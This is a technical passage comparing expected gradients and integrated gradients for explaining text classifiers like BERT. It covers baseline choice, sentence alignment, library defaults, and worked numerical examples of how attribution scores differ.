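| (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected gradients over (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 0 on average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1), their mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

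The output is 1 at the mean baseline, although it is 0 at both real baselines. The mean baseline also has the same x₂ value as the input, so x₂ gets a score of zero, even though neither real baseline has that value.

The size of the gap follows from the formulas. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean baseline values. Multiplying out the score of x₁ and averaging over the baselines gives

EG₁ = ½(x₁x₂ + x₁μ₂ − x₂μ₁ − E[b₁b₂]).

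Integrated gradients from the mean baseline gives the same expression with μ₁μ₂ in place of E[b₁b₂]. The difference is

EG₁ − IG₁(μ) = −½(E[b₁b₂] − μ₁μ₂) = −½ Cov(b₁, b₂).

The same steps give the same gap for x₂. In the example, E[b₁b₂] is 0 and μ₁μ₂ is 1, so the covariance is −1 and each score rises by 0.5. The gap is the same for every input because it depends only on how the two values vary together across the baselines. Averaging the baselines discards this information.

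In a linear model, F(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the score for feature i against a baseline x′ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Averaging over baselines with mean μ gives wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is also the score from the mean baseline. For any other function, completeness implies that the differences between the two scores (averaged score minus mean-baseline score) sum to F(μ) − E[F(x′)] over all features. This sum can be zero even when the differences for single features are not, because they may cancel.

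Both inputs have the same gap because integrated gradients divides an interaction between two inputs equally. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows this with a Taylor expansion, which splits the change in output into the effects of each input alone and the interactions between inputs. From the baseline (0, 2), raising x₁ alone by 2 would add 4 to the output, and lowering x₂ alone by 1 would change nothing. Together, the two changes add only 2, so the interaction is 2 − 4 = −2. Integrated gradients gives each input half of it, so the attributions are 4 − 1 = 3 and 0 − 1 = −1. BERT's attention layers also multiply quantities that come from different tokens, so averaging the embeddings of the background texts would not generally reproduce expected gradients.

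### Expected gradients with one baseline

If the background set contains only one baseline, every draw picks that baseline and only α varies. The expectation is then the integral that defines integrated gradients. The method therefore reduces to a stochastic estimator of integrated gradients, as Mei and Lin (2026) write in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*.

The only remaining difference is that expected gradients picks points on the line at random, while the usual implementation of integrated gradients spaces them by a fixed rule and so returns the same answer every time. For f = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the point at α is (2α, α) and the slopes there are α and 2α. Multiplying them by the distances 2 and 1 gives 2α for both x₁ and x₂. If the random draws of α are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the results are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, which average about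 0.93 instead of the exact score of 1.

If expected gradients with a large background set and integrated gradients with a padding baseline give different results, the cause could be the baselines, the random sampling, or both. Running expected gradients with only the padding baseline would isolate the effect of the sampling.

### Aumann–Shapley and SHAP values

Both methods belong to a family of scoring rules that began with the Shapley value in game theory. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

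φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all the sets of features without i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their values from the input and the others have their values from the baseline. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula gives the average over orders that the Shapley–Shubik method uses.

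The Aumann–Shapley value extends this idea to games with infinitely many tiny players. Suppose each feature moves to its final value in a huge number of tiny steps, and the steps of all the features come in a random order. At any moment, each feature has probably completed about the same fraction of its steps, so the path stays close to the straight line from baseline to input. The average total effect of a feature's steps is its integrated gradients score. Expected gradients averages these Aumann–Shapley scores over the background set.

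SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, are Shapley values in which v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If the features are independent, values from random background examples can fill in for the unknown features. A SHAP value is then the average of ordinary Shapley values over the same baselines that expected gradients would use.

For the product x₁x₂, the two kinds of score are equal. The effect of x₁ is (x₁ − b₁)b₂ if it switches first and (x₁ − b₁)x₂ if it switches second, so the average is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2, as before. The scores differ for x₁²x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so each feature has a Shapley value of one half. Integrated gradients divides such a term in proportion to the exponents, giving two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂.

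According to the SHAP software library, expected gradients approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the model is approximately linear between each background example and the input. Neither condition holds in general for a fine-tuned language classifier, because the words of a sentence depend on one another and the network is far from linear. Expected gradients scores on text are therefore best treated as averaged Aumann–Shapley scores, since the theory does not support calling them SHAP values.

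Expected gradients take less computation than exact Shapley values. Mei and Lin point out that exact Shapley values for n features require outputs for up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for a text of 20 tokens. The computation for expected gradients grows with the number of draws, and each gradient contributes to the scores of all the tokens at once.

### GradientExplainer and GradientSHAP

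The SHAP library computes expected gradients with its GradientExplainer class. According to its documentation, the user supplies a model and a background dataset, and by default the software takes 200 random draws for each prediction. Each draw selects one background example and one position on the line from that example to the input. The user can set the random seed to make the result repeatable and can ask for variances alongside the scores.

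Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, offers a similar calculation called GradientSHAP. By default, it draws a baseline only five times, so the scores for a prediction use at most five texts, even from a background set of 1,000. Captum recommends more than one baseline but does not require it. With one baseline and no noise, GradientSHAP is integrated gradients estimated at five random points between the baseline and the input.

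Both libraries interpolate whatever numbers they receive, so a user who wants to explain a text classifier must make sure they interpolate between embeddings, not token IDs.

Each library can also add normally distributed noise to the input before it picks a point on the line, an option that comes from SmoothGrad. The parameter local_smoothing in SHAP, or stdevs in Captum, sets the standard deviation of the noise. The default is zero in both libraries, although Captum's description makes noise sound like a standard part of the method. With noise, the scores add up to the average output on the noisy copies minus the average output on the baselines, so they no longer explain the output on the exact text. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)*, an image tutorial, recommends noise to get smoother attributions that better capture correlated regions. The case for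 using noise on text is weaker, because a token's embedding plus noise usually corresponds to no token.

Captum's multiply_by_inputs option, on by default, supplies the factor x − x′. Without it, the scores are average slopes, and completeness no longer holds. Captum can also return a convergence delta for each draw, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output. A large delta for one draw isn't a sign of an error, because the slope at one random point rarely equals the average slope along the line. For f = x₁x₂ above, a draw at α = 0.9 has a total of 3.6, although the true difference is 2. The mean delta over many draws is a more useful check.

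Other software uses the name GradientSHAP more loosely. The *gradient shap* documentation page for Interpreto, a library that explains text models, gives an example with a baseline of 0, a noise level of 0.1 and 20 perturbations. This example averages over noisy copies of the text and random points on the path, but it uses only one baseline. Reports of GradientSHAP results on text therefore need to state which baselines they used before readers can treat the results as evidence about expected gradients.

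### Does averaging remove the choice of baseline?

Erion and colleagues claim that expected gradients, unlike integrated gradients, doesn't require the user to choose a baseline input that means "nothing here", because the method represents ignorance of a feature by the range of values that the feature takes in the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a *Distill* article co-written by Sturmfels, one of those colleagues, objects that the user has to choose a distribution of baselines instead, and asks, "Have we simply postponed the problem?"

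Expected gradients uses the training data as a principled default for baselines. Supervised learning already assumes that training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, and anyone who trusts a classifier on new reviews has accepted that assumption. Using the training reviews as baselines therefore adds no assumption about what a typical input looks like, while an all-zero embedding has no comparable justification.

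But researchers have used many other distributions under the same formula:

- *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes random noise centred on the input as a common choice.
- *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) draws its baselines for images from a fixed Gaussian distribution and needs no training data at all.
- *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical images, runs expected gradients with 50 random training images and also with sets of counterfactuals, which are versions of the input altered so that the classification changes.
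- *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics that averages over background events, the ordinary collisions from which a detector has to pick out a signal.

The choice of baseline distribution changes what the scores measure. If the baselines are slightly noisy copies of the input, the average baseline output is usually close to the output on the input, so the scores sum to nearly zero. The *Distill* article shows that expected gradients then closely resembles SmoothGrad, with two differences. Expected gradients multiplies the gradients by the noise instead of the noisy input, and it takes them at points along the path between the input and the noisy copy instead of only at the noisy copy.

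Using training data as baselines still leaves open which examples to include. Suppose a classifier gives positive reviews a probability of 0.99 for "positive" and negative reviews a probability of 0.01. For a positive review, the scores add up to 0.49 if the background set is half positive and half negative, to about 0.10 if it is 90% positive, and to 0.98 if it is all negative. A developer could draw any of these sets from the same training data. Merrick and Taly's loan example showed the same effect with Shapley values on tabular data.

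*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects to another assumption, that all baselines deserve equal weight regardless of their relevance to the input, and proposes weights that depend on the input. This is reasonable when some comparisons are more informative than others, but weighting changes the distribution being averaged over, and the rule for setting the weights is another choice to make.

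The *Distill* article is therefore right that expected gradients does not remove the choice of baseline, but it reduces the influence of any one baseline. A feature that matches one baseline scores zero against it, but can still have a non-zero average if other baselines differ. The remaining choice is also easier to state and defend. Someone else can examine and repeat a comparison with a random sample of 200 training reviews, whereas a comparison with a text of zero vectors leaves it unclear how the classifier responds to such a text.

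For some questions, though, a single baseline is better. Mei and Lin, of the bank JPMorgan Chase, want to explain why a forecast of loan losses changed between two particular runs. The earlier run is the only suitable baseline, because averaging over other plausible runs would explain a different gap. Similarly, if a developer wants to know why a classifier changed its label after an edit to a review, the unedited review is the natural baseline. Mei and Lin advise anyone who does use a distribution to make sure it has a clear meaning and to record the baselines and the sampling procedure.

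## What changes when the baselines are real sentences?

Expected gradients subtracts each baseline from the input position by position, so the two must have the same number of tokens. Images can be resized to match, but real sentences rarely have the same length, so a developer has to cut or pad each baseline sentence to fit the input. Cutting or padding affects which words the method compares and what the scores add up to.

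### Lining up two sentences

The review "I hate this so much!" has six tokens, which fill eight positions once the tokenizer adds CLS and SEP. If the background sentence is "The film was slow, but the cast made me laugh.", six of its 12 tokens must be removed. The table shows the result of keeping the first six or the last six.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
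| Input | CLS | I | hate | this | so | much | ! | SEP |
| First six tokens | CLS | the | film | was | slow | , | but | SEP |
| Last six tokens | CLS | the | cast | made | me | laugh | . | SEP |

When the background sentence is cut to its first six tokens, the method compares "hate" with "film" and "so" with "slow", pairs that share only their position. The cut also changes the background sentence's meaning, because its first six tokens are an unfinished complaint while its last six are a complete, favourable clause.

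Over many draws, the method compares "hate" with all the words at position 2 in the background set, which may differ from those at position 6. Suppose a classifier gives each token a fixed score, regardless of position, and adds up the scores. If "film" scores 1 and the average background token scores 0.5 at position 2 and 0.1 at position 6, the attribution for "film" is 0.5 at position 2 and 0.9 at position 6, even though the classifier ignores word order. Starting each cut at a random place in a longer text reduces this effect because the mix of words becomes more similar across positions.

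A background sentence that is too short causes different problems. "A dull film." has four tokens, and the tokenizer would normally put SEP right after the full stop and then add two padding tokens. The input's "much" would then line up with SEP, and the input's SEP with padding, so SEP would receive part of the score. A developer can avoid this by placing the padding before SEP, but the classifier never processed that order in training. A developer can also draw only background texts that are at least as long as the input. This works well for short inputs, but for long ones it restricts the comparison to reviews by people who write long reviews.

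### Whose attention mask?

If both texts fill all eight positions, their attention masks are the same. But if padding is in its usual place, the mask for "A dull film." hides the last two positions. Applying that mask to the input would hide the exclamation mark and SEP. Those two tokens would score zero, and the scores would explain the output on a shortened review.

The mask must therefore come from the input for the scores to explain the classifier's actual prediction. The drawback is that the network then attends to the padding in a short baseline. Switching from one mask to the other partway along the line would not help, because the output could jump at the switch and no token's score would include that jump.

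Padding every text to a fixed length, such as 128 positions, does not avoid the need to cut background texts longer than the input, because the input's mask hides everything after its SEP token. Background words there do not affect the output.

### A working procedure

The following steps keep the special tokens aligned and use the input's mask throughout.

1. Split the input into tokens and count them, leaving out special tokens. The example has n = 6.
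2. Draw a text at random from the background set and split it in the same way. The example has 12 tokens.
3. If the background text has more than n tokens, keep a run of n from a random starting point. Here there are seven possible runs. If it has fewer than n, draw another text, or fill the gap with padding if the set has too few long texts.
4. Add CLS to the front and SEP to the end of both texts, which gives each of them eight positions.
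5. Look up the word embeddings to get two tables, X for the input and X′ for the baseline, each with eight rows and 768 columns.
6. Draw α at random between 0 and 1, compute X′ + α(X − X′), and run the result through the rest of the network with the input's mask.
7. Compute the gradient of the chosen logit, multiply it entry by entry by X − X′, and add up each row. The rows for CLS and SEP come to zero.
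8. Repeat steps 2 to 7, perhaps 200 times, and average the scores for each token.
9. Run every baseline through the classifier exactly as cut or padded, again with the input's mask. Compare the total of the scores with the output on the input minus the mean output on these baselines.

If step 3 draws the first run of six tokens, it adds one comparison of "hate" with "film" to the average for "hate". The next draw might compare "hate" with "plot" or "never".

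### What the scores add up to

Write cₙ(s) for a background text s after cutting or padding to n tokens. For K background texts, completeness becomes

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − (1/K) Σₖ F(cₙ(sₖ)).

If the cuts are random, the last term is also an average over the possible cuts. The equation does not include the classifier's output on the original sentences. SHAP likewise computes the expected output as an average over the tensors that the user supplies, which contain the cut versions.

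Using only part of a background sentence as the baseline can greatly change the sum of the attribution scores. The classifier gives "I hate this so much!" a probability of almost 1 for "negative". Suppose it gives the complete background sentence 0.10, its first six tokens 0.80 and its last six 0.05. The scores then add up to about 0.20 with the first six tokens as the baseline and about 0.95 with the last six. A developer who thinks the baseline is the complete sentence would expect about 0.90.

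The reference also changes with the length of the input. The same background set supplies six-token fragments for one review and 60-token passages for another, and the classifier's average output may differ between the two. Scores for reviews of different lengths therefore don't share a starting point. Developers can at least show the reference by reporting the average output from step 9 with each explanation.

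### What counts as a missing word?

When the baselines are whole training sentences, each missing word is replaced by the word at the same position in a training sentence. The words of each baseline belong together, so the classifier's input resembles its training text, except where sentences are cut off. But the baselines also express opinions, so a high score for "hate" may reflect both the presence of "hate" in the input and the loss of praise from the baseline.

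Drawing each baseline token independently, according to its frequency in the training texts, treats a missing word as a random word. Every baseline can match the input's length, and the mix of words is the same at every position. But because function words and punctuation are so frequent, much of the text would look like "the , of was a film". No review reads like that, so the classifier's output on such a baseline may mean little. Independent draws also discard the information about which words occur together. For the product function x₁x₂, with each input from a different token, the covariance between the baseline values is therefore zero, and averaging over many baselines gives the same scores as using the single mean baseline.

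A masked language model such as BERT can propose replacements that fit the surrounding text. If it fills the gap in "I ___ this so much!", likely candidates include "love", "hate" and "need". Each word is then compared with words the writer could plausibly have used instead. This solves the alignment problem and makes the comparison more specific, because "hate" is compared with other verbs. However, the context may reveal the sentiment of the missing word. In "a tedious, lifeless and ___ film", most proposals would be negative, so the third adjective would score close to zero even if the classifier relied on it. Expected gradients also moves all the tokens at once, so it needs a replacement for each. Replacing them all at once leaves the model with no context, while replacing them one after another makes each new word depend on earlier replacements, so the text may drift into a different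 subject.

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) similarly recommends a baseline that fits the context and stays within the natural distribution of the data, though for a method that replaces features instead of using gradients. In its example, a prompt describes a lawyer named Dave, and the user can replace "Dave" with names from a list of common first names. The comparison is easy to interpret because the user decided in advance what kind of word belongs in that slot, but free text such as a film review has no such slots.

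A small set of neutral sentences, such as "The film lasts two hours", represents a missing word with text that expresses no opinion. The developer can read every baseline and check that the classifier's output on each is neutral. Some may fail this check, because a classifier trained only on positive and negative reviews may give a confident label even to a plain fact. With only five sentences, each position is compared with at most five words, and a single odd word has a fifth of the weight.

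Mixing padding and mask baselines treats a missing word as a blank without deciding which blank is right. Neither baseline has to be cut to length. With equal weights, each score is the mean of the integrated gradients scores from the two baselines. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers such blanks separately for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Mixing them makes it harder to check whether they are neutral. If the classifier gives the padding text 0.9 for "negative" and the mask text 0.1, the average is 0.5, which looks neutral even though neither baseline is.

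For most purposes, whole training sentences are the easiest of these choices to defend, provided that most are long enough and the developer reports how they were cut. Replacements from a language model suit the narrower question of why the classifier reacted to this word rather than another that would have fitted.

### Giving some baselines more weight

Several proposals do not weight all baselines equally. For each baseline, *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* ranks the input's features by their integrated gradients scores. It then finds D, the number of top-ranked features it must mask before the model's score for the class falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. A small D suggests that the baseline led to a good ranking, so the method weights each baseline in proportion to 1/D.

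Suppose the method has to mask one token of a text against the first baseline, two against the second and four against the third. The values of 1/D are then 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which normalize to weights of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Completeness now holds relative to the weighted average of the classifier's outputs on the baselines. If those outputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the weighted average is about 0.37, compared with 0.50 under equal weights.

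The paper tested this on seven image classifiers. Compared with equal weights, the weighted version improved a deletion score, which measures how quickly the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, by 19% to 36%, and an overlap score by 6% to 19%. The deletion result is less impressive than it looks because the weights already favour baselines whose rankings make the output fall quickly. All six baselines were artificial: a black image, a white one, two plain colours taken from the picture, and two images of random noise. The results therefore provide little evidence about expected gradients with real examples as baselines.

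On text, the search would also need a neutral value for the features it masks, so the developer would still have to choose a blank token. A six-token review allows only six values of D, so many baselines would tie, and a difference of one token could halve a weight.

*BEE* (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation) notes that different evaluation measures favour different baselines. It therefore treats the baseline as random and learns a mixture of several baseline distributions, so that the explanation can adapt to a chosen measure. This is useful to someone who already trusts the measure, but a good result on that measure then comes partly from the tuning. *FRInGe* describes another approach, Shapley Integrated Gradients, which builds its set of baselines by proportional sampling to approximate the coalitions of features in the Shapley value.

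When the weights depend on the input, each review has its own reference, which makes it even harder to compare scores between reviews.

### What the software does with text

No common library cuts and aligns background sentences for expected gradients by default. SHAP's GradientExplainer has no default background for text and requires data that match the model's input tensors, so a user who wants real sentences has to cut or pad them first. SHAP usually handles text by pairing the classifier with a masker, as in *Using custom functions and tokenizers*. The masker hides parts of the text and needs no background sentences, so "SHAP values" for a text classifier are often not expected gradients.

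Captum's GradientSHAP has no default baseline, and it requires every baseline to have the same shape as the input except for the number of examples. Baselines can also come from a function that takes the input, which is a convenient place to cut background sentences to the input's length. If the user passes the attention mask as an additional argument, Captum repeats the input's mask for every draw, as the procedure above requires.

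Another part of Captum, which represents a text as tokens that are present or absent, does replace absent tokens by default, using token number 0. According to Captum's documentation, this is commonly the unknown-word token. In BERT's vocabulary it is the padding token, so a user who relies on the documentation could report the wrong baseline.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) had all helped to introduce expected gradients, but they used padding as the only baseline when they explained a DistilBERT film-review classifier. Their paper, *Explaining Explanations*, extends integrated gradients to interactions between pairs of features, and in it they write that they average over training examples where a single baseline is hard to choose. The "256 background samples" they report for the classifier are evidently points along one line rather than 256 texts, because the example code for their library,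 Path Explain, supplies one baseline, sets the number of samples to 256 and turns the expected gradients option off. The library's example of expected gradients uses tabular data, with the training set as the background.

The DistilBERT example also sets the attention mask to one at all 128 positions, including the padding after a short review. According to a comment in the code, this is not quite right but the output is fairly similar. The shortcut has a limited effect on the scores with a padding baseline, because the extra positions hold padding in both the input and the baseline, so they score zero. With real sentences as baselines, those positions would contain words in the baseline and padding in the input, and the padding would receive scores.

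Other text libraries build a single baseline automatically. For integrated gradients, ferret keeps the CLS and SEP tokens and puts padding between them. Inseq, a library for models that generate text, replaces every token except the end marker with the unknown-word token, or with padding if the tokenizer has no unknown-word token. When a user asked how to set a different baseline, a maintainer replied that the library did not support it. A feature request on GitHub proposes custom baselines, including averages over several of them, but a text baseline would need to have as many tokens as the input.

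Inseq also offers a "gradient_shap" method, which calls Captum's GradientSHAP. With the default settings, every draw for a single text uses the same constant baseline, so the result is integrated gradients. Interpreto's version does handle classifiers, but according to its parameter list, it adds noise to a single baseline. The draws therefore scatter around one point in the embedding space and never use another sentence as the baseline.

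A paper that reports GradientSHAP on text may therefore have used one constant baseline. If it used real sentences, it should explain how they were fitted to the input's length.

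## When do the two methods give the same words different scores?

The two methods can score the same words differently because they compare the text with different baselines. The scores from integrated gradients with a blank baseline account for the difference between the classifier's output on the text and its output on an empty text, while those from expected gradients with training texts as baselines account for the difference from its average output on those texts.

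Suppose a film-review classifier gives a review a probability of 0.98 for "positive". It gives an all-zero baseline 0.80, and the background reviews 0.52 on average. By completeness, integrated gradients divides 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 among the words, while expected gradients divides 0.98 − 0.52 = 0.46. For a scathing review with a probability of 0.05, the totals are −0.75 and −0.47. The total for expected gradients is higher by 0.28 both times, because the output on the review cancels out of the difference. If x′ is the blank baseline and b is a random background text,

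Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) − Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x′) − E[F(b)].

The gap is therefore the same for every review of a given length, and a developer can compute it before explaining any of them.

Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the question before the reference inputs. They note that in practice the reference output is usually either an average or the output on something like an empty string. A content moderator who wants to know why a classifier flagged one comment when it passes most others needs a comparison with ordinary comments. A developer who wants to know how the words moved the classifier away from its starting point needs a blank input, provided that the classifier treats it as empty.

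### Credit for neutral words

A classifier that adds up a fixed number of points for each word can illustrate how the difference in totals is divided among the words. Suppose the words in "the film was great" contribute 0, 0, 0 and 3 points towards "positive", and a zero vector contributes 0. Integrated gradients with the zero baseline gives the words exactly these scores. If the background set contains only negative reviews, whose tokens average −0.5 points at each position, expected gradients subtracts −0.5 from each word's points, which raises every score by 0.5.

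| Reference | the | film | was | great | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative reviews (average −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Positive reviews (average 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Balanced mixture (average 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the baselines are negative reviews, "the" gains credit because the word in its place in a negative review would, on average, score lower. The score is correct for that comparison, but a reader of the heat-map could easily conclude that the classifier treats "the" as praise. Long texts make this worse. In a 40-token review where "great" is the only word with any points, the 39 neutral tokens would together receive 19.5 points and "great" only 3.5.

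In this classifier, if the background average is the same at every position, the two methods' scores differ by the same amount for every word, so the signed scores rank the words in the same order. A heat-map that shades words by the absolute value of their scores can still change. If "okay" adds 0.4 points, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scores the words in "the film was okay" 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, while expected gradients with positive reviews as the background scores them −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.1, which gives "okay", the only opinion word, the palest shade.

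The two methods agree on this classifier only when the average background token is worth as much as the blank token. Using equal numbers of positive and negative reviews does not guarantee this. If the tokens of negative reviews average −0.7 points and those of positive reviews average 0.5, an even mixture averages −0.1, and expected gradients scores every word 0.1 higher than integrated gradients does.

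### When one class is rare

In toxicity detection, the task of flagging abusive comments, most comments in a typical dataset are harmless. As with film reviews, the class mix of the background set changes what the scores add up to. If the classifier gives toxic comments a probability of 0.95 for "toxic" and harmless ones 0.02, the scores for a toxic comment add up to about 0.84 when 10% of the background is toxic, and to 0.465 when half of it is.

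Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, argue for balancing the classes in the background set. They trained a small network to predict deaths in hospital from 21 measurements, such as age and oxygen saturation, and explained it with Deep SHAP, another method that uses a background set. Of the patients, 8.8% had died. They argue that a background with so few deaths lowers the reference output and probably leads to overestimated scores for the rare class. On a plot of the scores, they marked 14 points that broke the general trend, such as one that went against the link between old age and death. Raising the share of deaths in the background to 50% removed 11 of them.

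Calling the scores "overestimated" presupposes that the balanced reference is the correct one. The scores for the rare class are larger against the original background because there is a larger difference to explain. Having fewer odd points does not make a plot more faithful to the network, though it does make the plot easier to believe. The data were also tabular, and text classifiers may behave differently.

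For toxicity, balancing the background can even move the scores further from those of a blank baseline. Suppose another classifier adds up points, with 4 for an insult and 0 for everything else, and every toxic comment has ten tokens, one of them an insult. The average background token gets 0.04 points if 10% of the comments are toxic, and 0.2 if half of them are. Each harmless word in a toxic comment then scores −0.04 with the natural mixture and −0.2 with the balanced one, compared with 0 from a blank baseline. Praise and criticism can cancel in a balanced set of film reviews, but nothing in a harmless comment cancels an insult. The harmless class is already close to neutral, so adding toxic comments moves the average away from neutral.

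The natural mixture therefore suits the question of why a comment stood out from ordinary traffic, but a small sample may misrepresent it. With Captum's default of five draws and 10% toxic comments, about 59% of explanations would use no toxic baseline. The rest would use at least one, which would make their reference noticeably different. A developer should therefore report the class shares of the sampled baselines along with their average output.

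### Words that act together

When words interact, a balanced background no longer guarantees that the methods agree. Negation is a simple example. Let s be the sentiment of an adjective, −2 for "bad" and 2 for "good", and let n be −1 if "not" comes before it and 1 otherwise. A classifier with the output n × s gives "not bad" a score of 2 towards "positive". A blank baseline has n = 1 and s = 0.

From the blank, n falls by 2 while s averages −1, so "not" scores 2. The adjective's sentiment also falls by 2, but n averages 0 along the way, so "bad" scores 0. A background of four equally common phrases gives a different answer:

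| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "very good" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "very bad" | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| "not good" | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| "not bad" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gradients over the four phrases | 0 on average | 1 | 1 |

Both methods' scores total 2, but integrated gradients assigns all of it to "not", while expected gradients splits it equally between the two words. The phrase is positive because of "not" when compared with "very bad", and because of "bad" when compared with "not good". Negation is less common in real reviews. If only one phrase in ten contained "not", with good and bad adjectives equally common in both groups, expected gradients would give "not" 1.8 and "bad" 0.2, closer to the integrated gradients scores from the blank baseline.

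Janizek and colleagues found this kind of interaction in their DistilBERT film-review classifier. It gave "this movie was not bad" a 98.2% probability of being positive, while a small convolutional network, trained from scratch on the same data, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. To find out why, they used Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients again to a word's integrated-gradients score. This splits the score into a sum of the word's main effect and its interactions with each other word. In DistilBERT, "bad" was negative but had a positive interaction with "not". In the convolutional network, this positive interaction was mostly absent, and pairs such as "movie" and "bad" had negative interactions.

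The classifier n × s behaves like DistilBERT here. From the blank baseline, the main effect of "bad" is −1 and its interaction with "not" is 1, which add up to its score of 0. A single score per word does not show either number. Similarly, DistilBERT's score for "painfully" in "painfully funny" was negative, although the word had a large positive interaction with "funny".

The baseline affects these interactions because each interaction is proportional to how far both words move from the baseline. If a background phrase has "not" in the same position as the input, "not" doesn't move, so the interaction is zero for that draw. Expected gradients could therefore give "painfully" a quite different score, but Janizek and colleagues used only their padding baseline for this example.

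Their classifier also shows saturation. It gave "a bad movie" a probability of 0.9981 for "negative", and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" 0.9984. Since the total to be divided among the words hardly changed, each extra adjective left less for the others. With expected gradients, most of the total would come from comparisons with positive background reviews. Comparisons with equally negative reviews would add almost nothing to it, although single words could still have sizeable scores that cancel out.

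Interactions also make the scores depend on how common each word is. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring system that recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. In their data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good at lifting. For a male applicant who lifts well, the output is 1, and both features are equally necessary. KernelSHAP, which fills in missing features from the data, assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting well. Expected gradients gives the same scores if the system multiplies the two features, because Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on products. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 0.5 to each feature.

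Expected gradients gives a common feature little credit because most baselines already have it. In text, this affects "the" and the full stop more than rare words. This may suit someone who wants to know what makes a text unusual, but it could lead someone looking for the words the classifier needs to overlook a common one.

### Replacements with meanings of their own

A randomly drawn word may influence the classifier more than the word it replaces. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied this problem with Shapley values, which are computed by replacing some words of a text and leaving others in place. A fine-tuned BERT classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. Lu's reference ranking of the words, from most to least in favour of that label, was "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". Shapley values computed with randomly drawn replacements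 always ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but usually misplaced "plot" and "but". Drawing more replacements did not solve this.

Replacements that a language model chose to fit the context caused similar errors. The classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being "negative", but gave "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51. Compared with "practice", "plot" appears to count strongly against the "negative" label, because "practice" counts more strongly in its favour.

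Lu treats such results as distortions and proposes to give less weight to replacements about which the classifier is confident. The weight is the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the replacement, divided by its largest possible value. With two classes, a replacement with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 has a weight of about 0.47. Each draw then contributes

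f(text with the word) − weight × f(text with the replacement).

The weighted scores did better than the unweighted ones on removal tests of the fine-tuned BERT classifiers across five datasets covering sentiment, inference, intent and topic. For the example review, the weighted rankings mostly matched the reference.

The remedy can give credit to a word that the classifier ignores, a problem not visible in these results. The formula multiplies the second output by a weight but leaves the first unchanged. If both outputs are 0.6 and the weight is 0.47, the word scores about 0.32 instead of 0. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the output and the average. The reference ranking isn't known to be correct either, since Lu chose it by using similar measures to test rankings that researchers had suggested.

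This evidence is about Shapley values and applies to expected gradients only by analogy. Expected gradients changes all the words at once, so it never puts "practice" into the otherwise unchanged sentence. But its baselines also contain meaningful words, so the score for "plot" still depends on what it replaces. Whether that distorts the score depends on what the reader wants to know. The question "Why 'plot' and not 'practice'?" has a correct answer, though few people would ask it. Someone who wants to know what "plot" contributes by itself needs a more neutral comparison.

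### How closely do the scores agree in practice?

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) come closest to measuring the difference directly on text, in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. For each of five datasets, they fine-tuned three copies of DistilBERT and trained three copies of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text token by token in both directions. They explained 500 test examples per copy and used Kendall's τ to compare the word rankings from integrated gradients and Captum's GradientSHAP.

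τ is the share of all token pairs that the two methods rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | Task | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of single sentences | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.48 | 0.81 |
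| Quora | Whether two questions are duplicates | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.39 | 0.65 |

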